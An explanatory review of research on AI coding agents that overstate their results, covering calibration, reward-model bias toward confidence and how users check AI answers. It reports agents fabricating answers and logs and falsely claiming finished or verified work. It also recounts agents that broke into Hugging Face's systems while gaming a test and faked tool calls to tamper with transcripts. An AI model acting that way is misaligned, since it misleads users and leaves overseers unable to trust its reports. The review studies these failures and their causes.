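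In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The interview tool was broken and returned no answer to any of the sixteen questions. The agent invented all sixteen answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

Transluce also describes a milder case, where an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working". The page was behind a login, so the agent had never seen the link, but it had written the code for it and the update had gone through. Transluce considered this borderline overselling and not severe, since the user could check by glancing at the menu. A claim like this could still count towards the 37.24%, because the agent's record contained no verification of the link.

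Serious cases also appear in public incident reports. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identified 86 incidents in which an agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In 53, the agent fabricated evidence such as logs, and in 50 it presented flawed or unchecked work with unwarranted authority.

One agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorized change when it hadn't. Another called its code ready for release although it contained 16 serious security flaws. People tend to write up failures that caused them trouble, so we can't tell from these reports how common such behaviour is.

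### The cost of sorting it out

Of all the problems that Tang and colleagues found, including those that didn't involve a false report, 90.50% only wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust. About 8.5% damaged code or other systems, and in 11 of the 16,118 episodes the damage was hard to reverse.

Yang and colleagues measured the effort spent on false reports specifically. They followed 286 cases from the delivery of the report to the last activity that dealt with the problem. A few cases lacked some measurements.

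| Follow-up per case | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 3 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Agent responses | 22 | 36.7 | 86 |
| Tool calls | 19 | 35.2 | 86 |
| Recorded time (minutes) | 5.57 | 12.71 | 32.31 |

A few long cases raise the means well above the medians. A typical case took three messages from the user and less than six minutes of recorded time, but one in ten took more than half an hour.

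The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool use. It excludes the time between the agent's output and the user's next message, even if the user spends an hour reading the report, testing the software or looking for the fault in the wrong place before objecting.

In another respect, the figures overstate the harm from a false claim, because they include work that was needed anyway. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged some code and run 225 tests successfully, but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. The user noticed that the original request still showed conflicts, and the agent eventually sent the code to the right copy. It would still have had to do this if it had accurately reported that the code hadn't arrived. To isolate the harm from the claim itself, researchers would have to compare similar unfinished jobs, some reported accurately and others not.

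Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these cases. A model labelled the emotion in 849 of their messages, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Of these messages, 40.28% showed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions. The rate was highest, at about 74%, in messages where users first challenged a claim. Excluding those messages, it was still 30.71%, so users' annoyance often lasted beyond their first objection.

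Some of that annoyance was probably about the software. Yang and colleagues did not match the comparison messages on whether anything was broken, and a user whose program still crashes may be unhappy even if the agent described the problem accurately. The labels also don't measure whether users trusted the agent less afterwards.

### Failures and users missing from the logs

Tang and colleagues could find a problem only if the developer mentioned it in the conversation. Their figures would therefore miss cases where the developer believed a false report or repaired the code by hand without mentioning it.

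*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) suggests that this gap could be large. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no sign of it. Most conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no chance to object, but the share was still 50% in longer conversations.

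They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed less often, and most of their failures were still invisible, as expected when the user never gets to reply. These were general conversations, so the 50% figure doesn't apply directly to coding sessions, where a developer often finds out quickly that a program doesn't run.

The logs also leave out many kinds of user. The developers in SWE-chat chose to install a logging tool and publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. They can read code and run tests, so the logs can't show how often someone fixing a home computer would catch a false report.

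Sessions that developers gave up on may be missing too, since the logging tool links each log to saved code. A model rated the recorded sessions' success at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses with a recorded model in the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. The other logs in that study don't record which model the developer used. So neither Tang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues can say whether Claude agents misreport their work more or less often than other companies' agents.

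The two studies also overlap because Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from problems that Tang and colleagues had already found. Any kind of false report that GPT-5.4 tended to miss in that search would be missing from both. The 435 work reports are a separate sample that doesn't depend on the search, but they also come from SWE-chat, so the 37.24% still needs checking against sessions from other developers and other agents.

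## Why do assistants overstate their chances and their results?

Proposed explanations for overconfidence range from how a model reviews finished work to how developers reward the model during training, and several could be true at once. To show that a factor causes overconfidence, researchers have to change it and see whether the overconfidence changes. They have done this for some of these factors, mostly with small models or small samples.

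### A convincing patch

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch caused the jump from 45% to 82% in the dark-mode task by distracting the reviewer from what could go wrong.

That jump was unusual. Across all 100 tasks, GPT's average estimate was only about 3 points higher after seeing the patch, while Claude's was 3 points lower and Gemini's 22 points lower. All three models were also at least 35 points too optimistic before there was any patch. A convincing patch may explain why reviewing the work didn't correct the estimates, but something else must have made them high initially.

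Kaddour and colleagues also had some reviewers look for bugs before giving an estimate. One failed patch, for a library catalogue, added a new identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later step would leave the identifier out of the results. Overall, the share of failed patches rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45% when reviewers looked for bugs first.

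This is evidence that the instructions caused the difference, because nothing else was changed. But a reviewer told to find problems may lower every estimate, whether or not the patch works. GPT seems to have done this, since its estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. A larger drop for failed patches is what we would expect if the reviewers found real flaws, but there were so few successful patches that these differences could be due to chance. The reviewers told to find bugs also took nearly twice as many steps, so the extra effort may have helped.

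### Favouring its own work

A model might overrate its own patch because it recognises its way of solving problems. Kaddour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models recognised and favoured their own text. To test whether this explained the overconfidence, they had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches, in a sample of 25. The table gives the average estimated chance that a patch was correct.

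| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT's patches may have been better, since GPT solved 35% of the full set of 100 tasks and Gemini solved 22%. On average, the models rated their own patches at 73% and each other's at 71%, so these ratings show little sign of favouritism.

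The reviewers were overconfident in every condition. Even the lowest average, 51%, was more than twice Gemini's success rate on the full set. A model's preference for its own work therefore can't be the main reason for its overconfidence, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. The test didn't include Claude or any patches by human programmers, so it doesn't show whether models overrate AI-written code in general.

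### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, many times over. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose confident answers, the assistant may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

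Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to existing answers. When two copies of an answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) above the one with low confidence (0 to 3), whether people had preferred or rejected the answer.

To find out whether an assistant learns this bias, the researchers retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The retraining minimised

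$$-\,E\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)+\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1.

They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in different ways. The table shows its expected calibration error (lower is better) when it answered without reasoning first.

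| Question set | Before RLHF | RLHF, no confidence questions | RLHF with confidence questions, original reward model | RLHF with confidence questions, retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Science | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
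| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Ordinary RLHF reduced the calibration error on four of the six sets here, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harming calibration. The harm is clearer when some training prompts asked the model for its confidence, so that the reward model scored confidence statements directly. With the original reward model, the error then rose above its starting point on five sets. With the retrained one, the error was lower on all six, and accuracy changed by three points or less. Replacing the original reward model with a retrained one also reduced the error on all six sets for another small model, Mistral 7B.

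The last two columns come from training on the same prompts with different reward models, so they are good evidence that a biased reward model can cause overconfidence. However, the models were small and were answering quiz questions. They also stated their confidence because the prompt asked for it, which is slightly different from an assistant writing "this will fix it" unprompted.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, used ordinary wording instead of numerical scores. It gave five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, plain answers and answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

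An unbiased reward model would score wrong answers higher when they are hedged and right answers higher when they are stated plainly. The reward models came closer to this after Fein and colleagues removed their internal representation of hedging. So the bias did not come only from the models' inability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers didn't train any assistants with these reward models, so they can't say how much of the bias an assistant would learn.

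The bias may come from the people who compare the answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports an earlier finding that reward models gave negative scores to hedged statements, which suggests that human preference data contains the same bias. Plain statements also scored higher than emphatic ones, so "the driver is out of date" might score higher than both "I think the driver is out of date" and "the driver is definitely out of date". *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty because they want complete answers, which is plausible but not backed by an experiment in the paper.

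### No credit for "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations on the way researchers score models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p$, so even a very poor guess beats admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing is worthwhile only when

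$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer would lose one point on average by giving it, so it should output "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a patch repairs a program. Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

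This argument explains why an agent would submit a doubtful patch instead of giving up. It doesn't fully explain why the agent would call the patch finished. SWE-bench tests only the code, so an agent gets the same score whether it warns that the patch will probably fail or promises that it will work. The scoring would cause false assurances only if the habit of guessing carried over into how the agent describes its guesses.

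Kalai and colleagues prove which strategy scores best, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules to see whether the rules change the models' confidence. A follow-up, *I-CALM* (2026), states the payoffs in an existing model's prompt. This can test whether a model responds to an incentive when answering, but not whether earlier scoring made it overconfident.

Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to a model's initial training, before any test scores its answers. They show that models will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this initial training. The meaning of an obscure error code may be a similar kind of fact. The scoring argument is meant to explain why later training doesn't teach the model to answer "I don't know."

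### Rewards for looking finished

Some training rewards the agent's report as well as its work. If a grader reads a summary without checking the record, a convincing account of unfinished work can score as high as finished work. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the false claims in OverclaimBench. Claiming to have finished a long, tedious task takes no more effort than claiming to have finished an easy one, but it saves the agent much more work.

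In an essay, Greenblatt (2026) describes agents as overselling incomplete work because they pursue "apparent success". Work by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, including when a grader favours completion over honesty. That sensitivity would help explain overclaiming, but it is not a measure of how often agents overclaim to users.

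Smyth and colleagues describe two ways in which training could produce false reports. In specification gaming, the agent sometimes reports unfinished work as finished during training, and the grader rewards it. In goal misgeneralization, the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports. The grader makes no mistakes, but the agent never has to learn the difference between finishing a task and saying that it has finished. Its reports become false only when it meets a harder task. Better graders would help with specification gaming, but goal misgeneralization requires harder training tasks.

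Training also often gives a single reward for a whole run. Suppose an agent repairs a program correctly but says it ran every test when it ran only half. If the grader rewards the repair, the reward also reinforces the false claim.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect its own training, but outsiders can't check the explanation. OpenAI also reports that training on impossible tasks reduced the problem. This supports the idea that rewards affect how honestly a model reports, though the training could have helped even if the false claims had a different cause.

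Patterns in agents' behaviour provide weaker evidence that training rewards cause overstatement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks, as this explanation predicts, but harder tasks also leave more room for honest mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reports grew as a share of coding problems while faulty code shrank. They suggest this happened because rewards may favour working code, which is easier to measure than honest reporting. But the mix of agents and users in the logs also changed over time, which could explain the trend. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training rewards caused the overclaims they measured.

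### Checks that don't reach the result

An assistant that helps only by chat can't see the user's computer. An agent that runs commands can see more, but its checks may still miss a problem. For example, the plugin started with a stand-in program but hung in the real one.

How much a successful check should raise an agent's confidence depends on how often a bad fix would also pass it. Suppose a fix has a 50% chance of working, and a working fix always passes the check. If 80% of bad fixes pass too, then after a pass the chance that the fix works is

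$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.8}\approx 56\%$$

If only 5% of bad fixes pass a check, the chance that a passing fix works can be 95%. An agent that says "fixed" after either this check or one that most bad fixes pass is treating the two as equally good, although passing the weaker check gives almost no evidence that the fix works.

Tang and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly in real sessions, where agents claimed that work was complete when the results were partial or unverified. Sessions with faulty code were also somewhat more likely than chance would predict to contain an inaccurate report. Honest misjudgement would produce this link, since an agent that doesn't notice a bug will tend to report that the code works.

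In other cases, the agent had the information it needed. In about 28% of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, and said it had met a condition set by the developer despite visible evidence that it hadn't. The agents in OverclaimBench could also have opened every file, and their own records listed what they had read.

Limited information can't explain optimism by itself. An assistant that can't see whether a printer works has as much reason to expect failure as success, and it could say so. If it says "it's fixed" instead, something else must be pushing it towards the hopeful answer, possibly the rewards for confidence and apparent success.

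We can't tell from the logs how much each cause contributes. Tang and colleagues used a model to label the causes of inaccurate reports, and for 48% of those reports it couldn't determine a cause from the conversation. In a controlled test, researchers would give the same agent the same faults, let it run the real program in only half of its attempts, and compare its reports from the two halves.

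### Is it lying?

Lying ordinarily means saying something you believe to be false in order to mislead someone. The claim that an assistant lied is therefore about what it believed and intended, as well as whether its statement was true.

Identifying an overclaim takes much less evidence than showing intent, because the agent's record is enough. Smyth and colleagues defined the term this way so that they wouldn't have to infer intent. The record could look the same whether the agent lost track of what it had done, wrote the kind of sentence that usually ends such reports, or wrote whatever seemed most likely to satisfy the reader.

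Some cases look more deliberate, such as when agents given an impossible task wrote the missing document themselves. Those agents had evidence in their context that they hadn't obtained the document, so ignorance is a poor explanation. But a model can fail to use information in its context, as the model that approved the flawed proof may have done.

There is also evidence that agents falsify records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a cybersecurity test. According to METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts had tried ways of tampering with them. This tampering is hard to describe without mentioning a purpose, because it helps only if someone reads the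 result. But these agents were trying to beat a test, so their behaviour doesn't establish why another agent falsely tells a user that it read a file.

If a user asks an assistant why it claimed to have run a test, the reply comes from the same model and may be no more accurate than the original claim. The reasoning that the model writes before it answers is better evidence of why it made the claim, especially if it contains a plan to hide something. However, Smyth and colleagues point to studies in which such reasoning left out what had influenced the answer, so the lack of a written plan doesn't prove that the mistake was innocent.

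A better test would vary what the agent expects the reader to see. Researchers could stop several copies of an agent at the same point in an unfinished review, tell half of them that the user will receive the full log, and ask all of them for a report. If the copies that expected the log to stay private made more false claims, their reports would depend on the chance of being caught, and honest mistakes shouldn't depend on that. But mentioning the log might reduce false claims just by reminding the agent to check it, so the researchers would also need to remind a third group to check the log without telling it that the user will see it.

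Until such tests exist, "overclaim" and "false report" are fairer descriptions than "lie" in most cases. The user is misled either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. An agent that misjudges its work needs better checks, but one that has learned to look successful may learn to pass them without doing the work.

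## What does a probability that nobody asked for tell the user?

When an assistant adds "I'm 95% sure this will work", the number is useful only if the user knows what event it refers to and how often predictions made with that confidence come true. Researchers know a fair amount about the probabilities assistants give when asked, but very little about the ones they volunteer.

### What the 95% could refer to

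Suppose the agent in the invented backup session has found a "permission denied" error in the log. Its 95% could refer to the diagnosis, the next command or the whole repair.

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| A missing permission is stopping the backup | 95% |
| The next command restores the permission without an error | 99% |
| Tonight's backup completes | 56% |

The last figure assumes that the backup will fail if the diagnosis is wrong, and that once the permission is back, there is a 60% chance that nothing else, such as an expired password or a full drive, stops the backup (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.56). The agent can be right to be 95% sure of its diagnosis, but a user who takes 95% as the chance that tonight's backup will work will overestimate that chance by 39 percentage points.

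The whole repair can also be more likely to work than the diagnosis is to be right, because a restart along the way may fix a fault the assistant misdiagnosed.

The opening example in the paper by Kaddour and colleagues shows how easily these events get mixed up. Before work began on a software repair, the estimated chance of success was 72%, partly because the error message "points directly to the problem". Midway through, it was 78%, because the agent had "correctly diagnosed the problem". A reviewer of the finished patch gave it 92%, and one told to look for bugs gave it 85%, but the patch failed. The researchers had asked about the whole task, yet the midway estimate rested mainly on the diagnosis. When an assistant volunteers a number, nobody has defined which event it refers to.

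One remedy is to attach a confidence score to each claim, as *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) does, so that a low score can prompt a check of that claim. In the backup session, the agent could write that it is about 95% sure the permission is missing but only 55% sure that tonight's backup will finish.

### How often do assistants volunteer a number or a hedge?

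Nobody seems to have published a count of how often assistants volunteer percentages during technical help. Most studies of stated confidence ask the model for it, and even studies of hedging may ask for hedges. The main experiments in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), for example, prompted models to convey their uncertainty "by precisely hedging" their answers.

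Models express certainty or uncertainty much more often when asked to. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which tested models from 2023, found that only 5% of answers expressed either by default. The share was 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 65% when it asked for expressions of certainty or uncertainty.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured unrequested hedges, though on factual questions rather than repairs. They gave five open-weight models 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" omits that the chief is Geronimo. Two raters classified the wording of the answers, counting "I think" and "might" as hedges, but not plain statements or words like "likely".

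The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, so a hedge was a useful warning. But an unhedged answer was wrong 40% of the time, and the wording as a whole separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

When a key detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, the share of wrong answers was 52%, up from 39% for complete questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

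Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and set reasoning to its lowest level or switched it off. Both choices may have reduced hedging. Because "likely" didn't count as a hedge, the 75.3% of wrong answers counted as unhedged did not all express certainty. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used words like "definitely".

Even good data on requested numbers might not apply to volunteered ones, because the assistant chooses which numbers the user sees. Suppose every fix has a 70% chance of working, but the assistant's estimate is 50%, 70% or 90% equally often. If researchers ask for a number every time, the estimates average 70%, so the assistant shows no overconfidence on average. If it volunteers a number only when its estimate is 90%, every number the user sees is 20 points too high. An assistant that gave numbers mainly when in doubt would tend to give numbers that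 were too low.

### What requested numbers look like

Across six sets of questions, the 11 models tested by Michael and colleagues stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. One set, LifeEval, asked them to predict a person's age at death, given the person's sex and a minimum age. They also had to state the chance that the prediction would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the actual chance, based on US life tables, was 10%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 81% and the actual chance was 92%.

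Most of the stated numbers were round. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the answers from ordinary chat models and 61.1% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%.

| Model | Multiples of 5% | Average confidence | Average actual chance | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 53% | 54% | 0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90% | 53% | 55% | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 50% | 54% | 0.063 |
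| GPT-4o | 100% | 60% | 55% | 0.085 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 64% | 54% | 0.098 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 100% | 80% | 53% | 0.267 |

Rounding a probability to the nearest 5% does little harm by itself, because it moves the number by at most 2.5 points and adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash but was better calibrated. How closely the stated probabilities tracked the difficulty of the question mattered more than rounding. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the other models.

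Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring such answers. A study that requires a number can therefore leave out some of the hedges that models produce unprompted.

Very high probabilities can be especially uninformative. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates for finished patches clustered near 100% whether or not the patch worked, and only about 20% of the patches it rated that high did work. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished questions, some of them unanswerable. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline.

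The numbers also depend on how the question is worded. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates and also made the three models agree less often. They agreed on the outcome in 44% of tasks, about half as often as when they made predictions before the work began, and 38% of those shared predictions were right, about three times the earlier share. A volunteered number is not a response to a standard question, so it may vary with whatever the user wrote.

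Comparing a model's stated confidence with other signals, such as token probabilities, doesn't settle which to believe. Michael and colleagues found that the two had similar calibration errors in GPT-4o and two Llama models, with stated confidence often slightly better. But the models had reasoned before answering, which can inflate token probabilities.

Tran compared several measures of confidence in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. As the user kept talking, stated confidence fell while the token probability of the answer often rose. A third measure, the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true, hardly changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. A user who sees only the stated number can't tell that the other measures differ from it.

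### A confidence signal in the code editor

A code editor that marks doubtful suggestions also gives an estimate that nobody requested. Koohestani and colleagues studied whether such a signal would be accurate enough to show. They used almost 25 million records of code suggestions, collected from about 760,000 devices in the first half of 2025. The suggestions came from one small model, and developers accepted 26% of them.

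The model's raw confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was a poor guide to acceptance, with an ECE of 0.30. The researchers lowered the ECE to 0.09 with Platt scaling, which uses past outcomes to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into a probability. The adjusted probabilities were fairly well calibrated but hardly helped anyone choose between suggestions. Their Brier skill score was −0.015, which means they were slightly less accurate than forecasting the average acceptance rate every time.

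Adjusting the curve to each developer raised the skill score to 0.020, which is still very small. Adjusting it to each developer's projects gave a worse score than the general curve where there was little data.

The researchers also asked developers how they would like to see such a signal, and concluded, on thin evidence, that they prefer colours to numbers. The survey of 153 developers compared two designs that both used yellow markings, so nobody could choose a number. The preference for non-numerical signals came from earlier sessions with three designers and interviews with five developers, who said they couldn't tell what to do from a score alone and asked for explanations. In the survey, both designs got a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5, and about one in nine respondents rejected both.

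### "Likely" and "should work"

Assistants can also express confidence in words, but people translate the same words into different probabilities. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several earlier studies of how people read such phrases.

| Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% |
| Quite likely | 72% |
| Rather likely | 69% |
| Somewhat likely | 59% |
| Not likely | 21% |

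Individual readings vary widely around these averages. In one of the combined studies, from 1982, the middle half of readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. "Possible" is even vaguer, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), "possible" is nevertheless one of five phrases whose readings overlap enough for use in standard scales in medicine and intelligence work.

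In experiments cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people also took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. If this also applies to repairs, "this might erase your files" would sound more probable than "this might reset your wallpaper", even if the assistant meant the same probability both times.

None of these figures covers "should work". That phrase is also ambiguous because it can be a forecast or can mean only that the fix is designed for this kind of fault.

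Language models translate phrases such as "unlikely" into numbers much as people do, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites an earlier finding that a model's own belief about a statement influences its reading of the phrase more than it would for a person. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) separates the model's belief from its reading by asking what someone else believes, as in "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today," and compares models with 94 people who gave numbers for such phrases. This influence could matter when agents share work, because a main agent might read a subagent's "probably" as stronger if it already favours that diagnosis.

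Models also use these phrases inconsistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the phrases models used did not reliably match how often the models were right. So when an assistant writes "likely", the user doesn't know what probability it means or how often the assistant is right when it uses the word. If the assistant gives a number instead, the user knows the probability but still doesn't know how often the assistant is right when it gives that number.

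### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included the rules "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Both were guidelines, the rules that other instructions override most easily. They may no longer apply in that form, because an update on August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for older models (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*).

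Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic's summary of it mentions "high standards of honesty". *Claude's Constitution*, an outside summary by hugobowne, lists "calibrated" among the qualities that honesty requires.

Calibration is a stricter requirement than expressing uncertainty. An assistant that writes "this should work" before every repair has expressed some uncertainty, even if most of the repairs fail. To be calibrated, it must express the right amount. It can do so in words or in numbers, so neither requirement means it must volunteer percentages.

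Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will hedge when it should. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave 80% of its wrong answers without a hedge, though the instruction to be concise may have taken priority. In OpenAI's own measurements of compliance with its Model Spec, later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s overall. That score covers the whole document, so a model could score well and still hedge too rarely.

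### When is a number worth giving?

One argument for volunteering a probability is that people can check it against results, whereas "should work" is compatible with almost any record. If an assistant gives each of ten independent fixes a 95% chance of working, and those estimates are accurate, three or more will fail only about 1% of the time. A tally of ten repairs could thus expose serious overconfidence. Few users will keep one, and their model may change before they reach ten. A company's support desk could keep the tally for them, provided that someone later checks the outcome each probability refers to.

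A user can also use a probability to decide what to do next. Suppose a failed repair would erase files that take ten hours to recreate, and copying them first takes an hour. Copying is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10%, so she can skip it if the repair has a 95% chance of success, but not if it has an 80% chance. She can't make that decision from "should work." But if the assistant says 95% when the real chance is 80%, she skips the copy and loses two hours on average, instead of the one hour copying would have taken. She would have been better off without a number if she usually copies her files first.

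Warnings also have to appear on the answers that are actually wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34% when hedges appeared on exactly those answers, but hedges based on the model's own uncertainty had no significant effect.

The main objection to numbers is false precision. "95%" looks like a success rate from past repairs, even if the assistant has no such record. The assistant can reduce this impression by rounding and giving its reasons, for example "about 80%, because the drive may also be full". Neither rounding an estimate nor replacing it with "very likely" will correct it if it is 20 points too high, and "very likely" makes the error harder to notice. Sounding sure can also make users hesitate. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), a study of developers working with an agent, found that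 this sometimes happened even when the agent's changes were correct.

A probability can also be clutter, especially when the next test is quick. Suppose restarting a printer takes two minutes and has a 30% chance of fixing it, while reinstalling its software takes an hour and has a 60% chance, and at most one of them can work. Restarting first takes 44 minutes on average (2 + 0.7 × 60), and reinstalling first takes 61 (60 + 0.4 × 2). Restarting first is faster on average unless its chance of working is below 2%, so the assistant can suggest it without giving a probability.

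The designers whom Koohestani and colleagues consulted recommended showing little by default and giving details on request. That suits quick, low-risk steps, but the user may not know to request a probability before a step that she can't undo. She may also need one after several quick fixes have failed, when she has to choose between carrying on and calling a technician. For that choice, the chance that the assistant will fix the fault at all is more useful than the chance that the next command will work.

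## How do confident claims affect what users trust and check?

People don't always follow advice from an assistant they say they trust, and they sometimes follow advice from one they say they distrust. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires, and reliance by recording what people do, such as whether they submit the assistant's answer or look for another source. A trust questionnaire can't measure whether reliance is appropriate, meaning that users accept correct help and check or reject wrong help.

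People's reports of their own checking can also be misleading. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. Participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, depending on the version they saw, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

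### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first part, 122 people each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions, with default explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, distinguished them more accurately (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78).

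People also overestimated how often the answers to the exam questions were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% right. Participants may have expected the accuracy they were used to from chatbots, so they might overestimate less in ordinary use. That expectation wouldn't explain the participants' low AUROC, which depends only on the order of their estimates.

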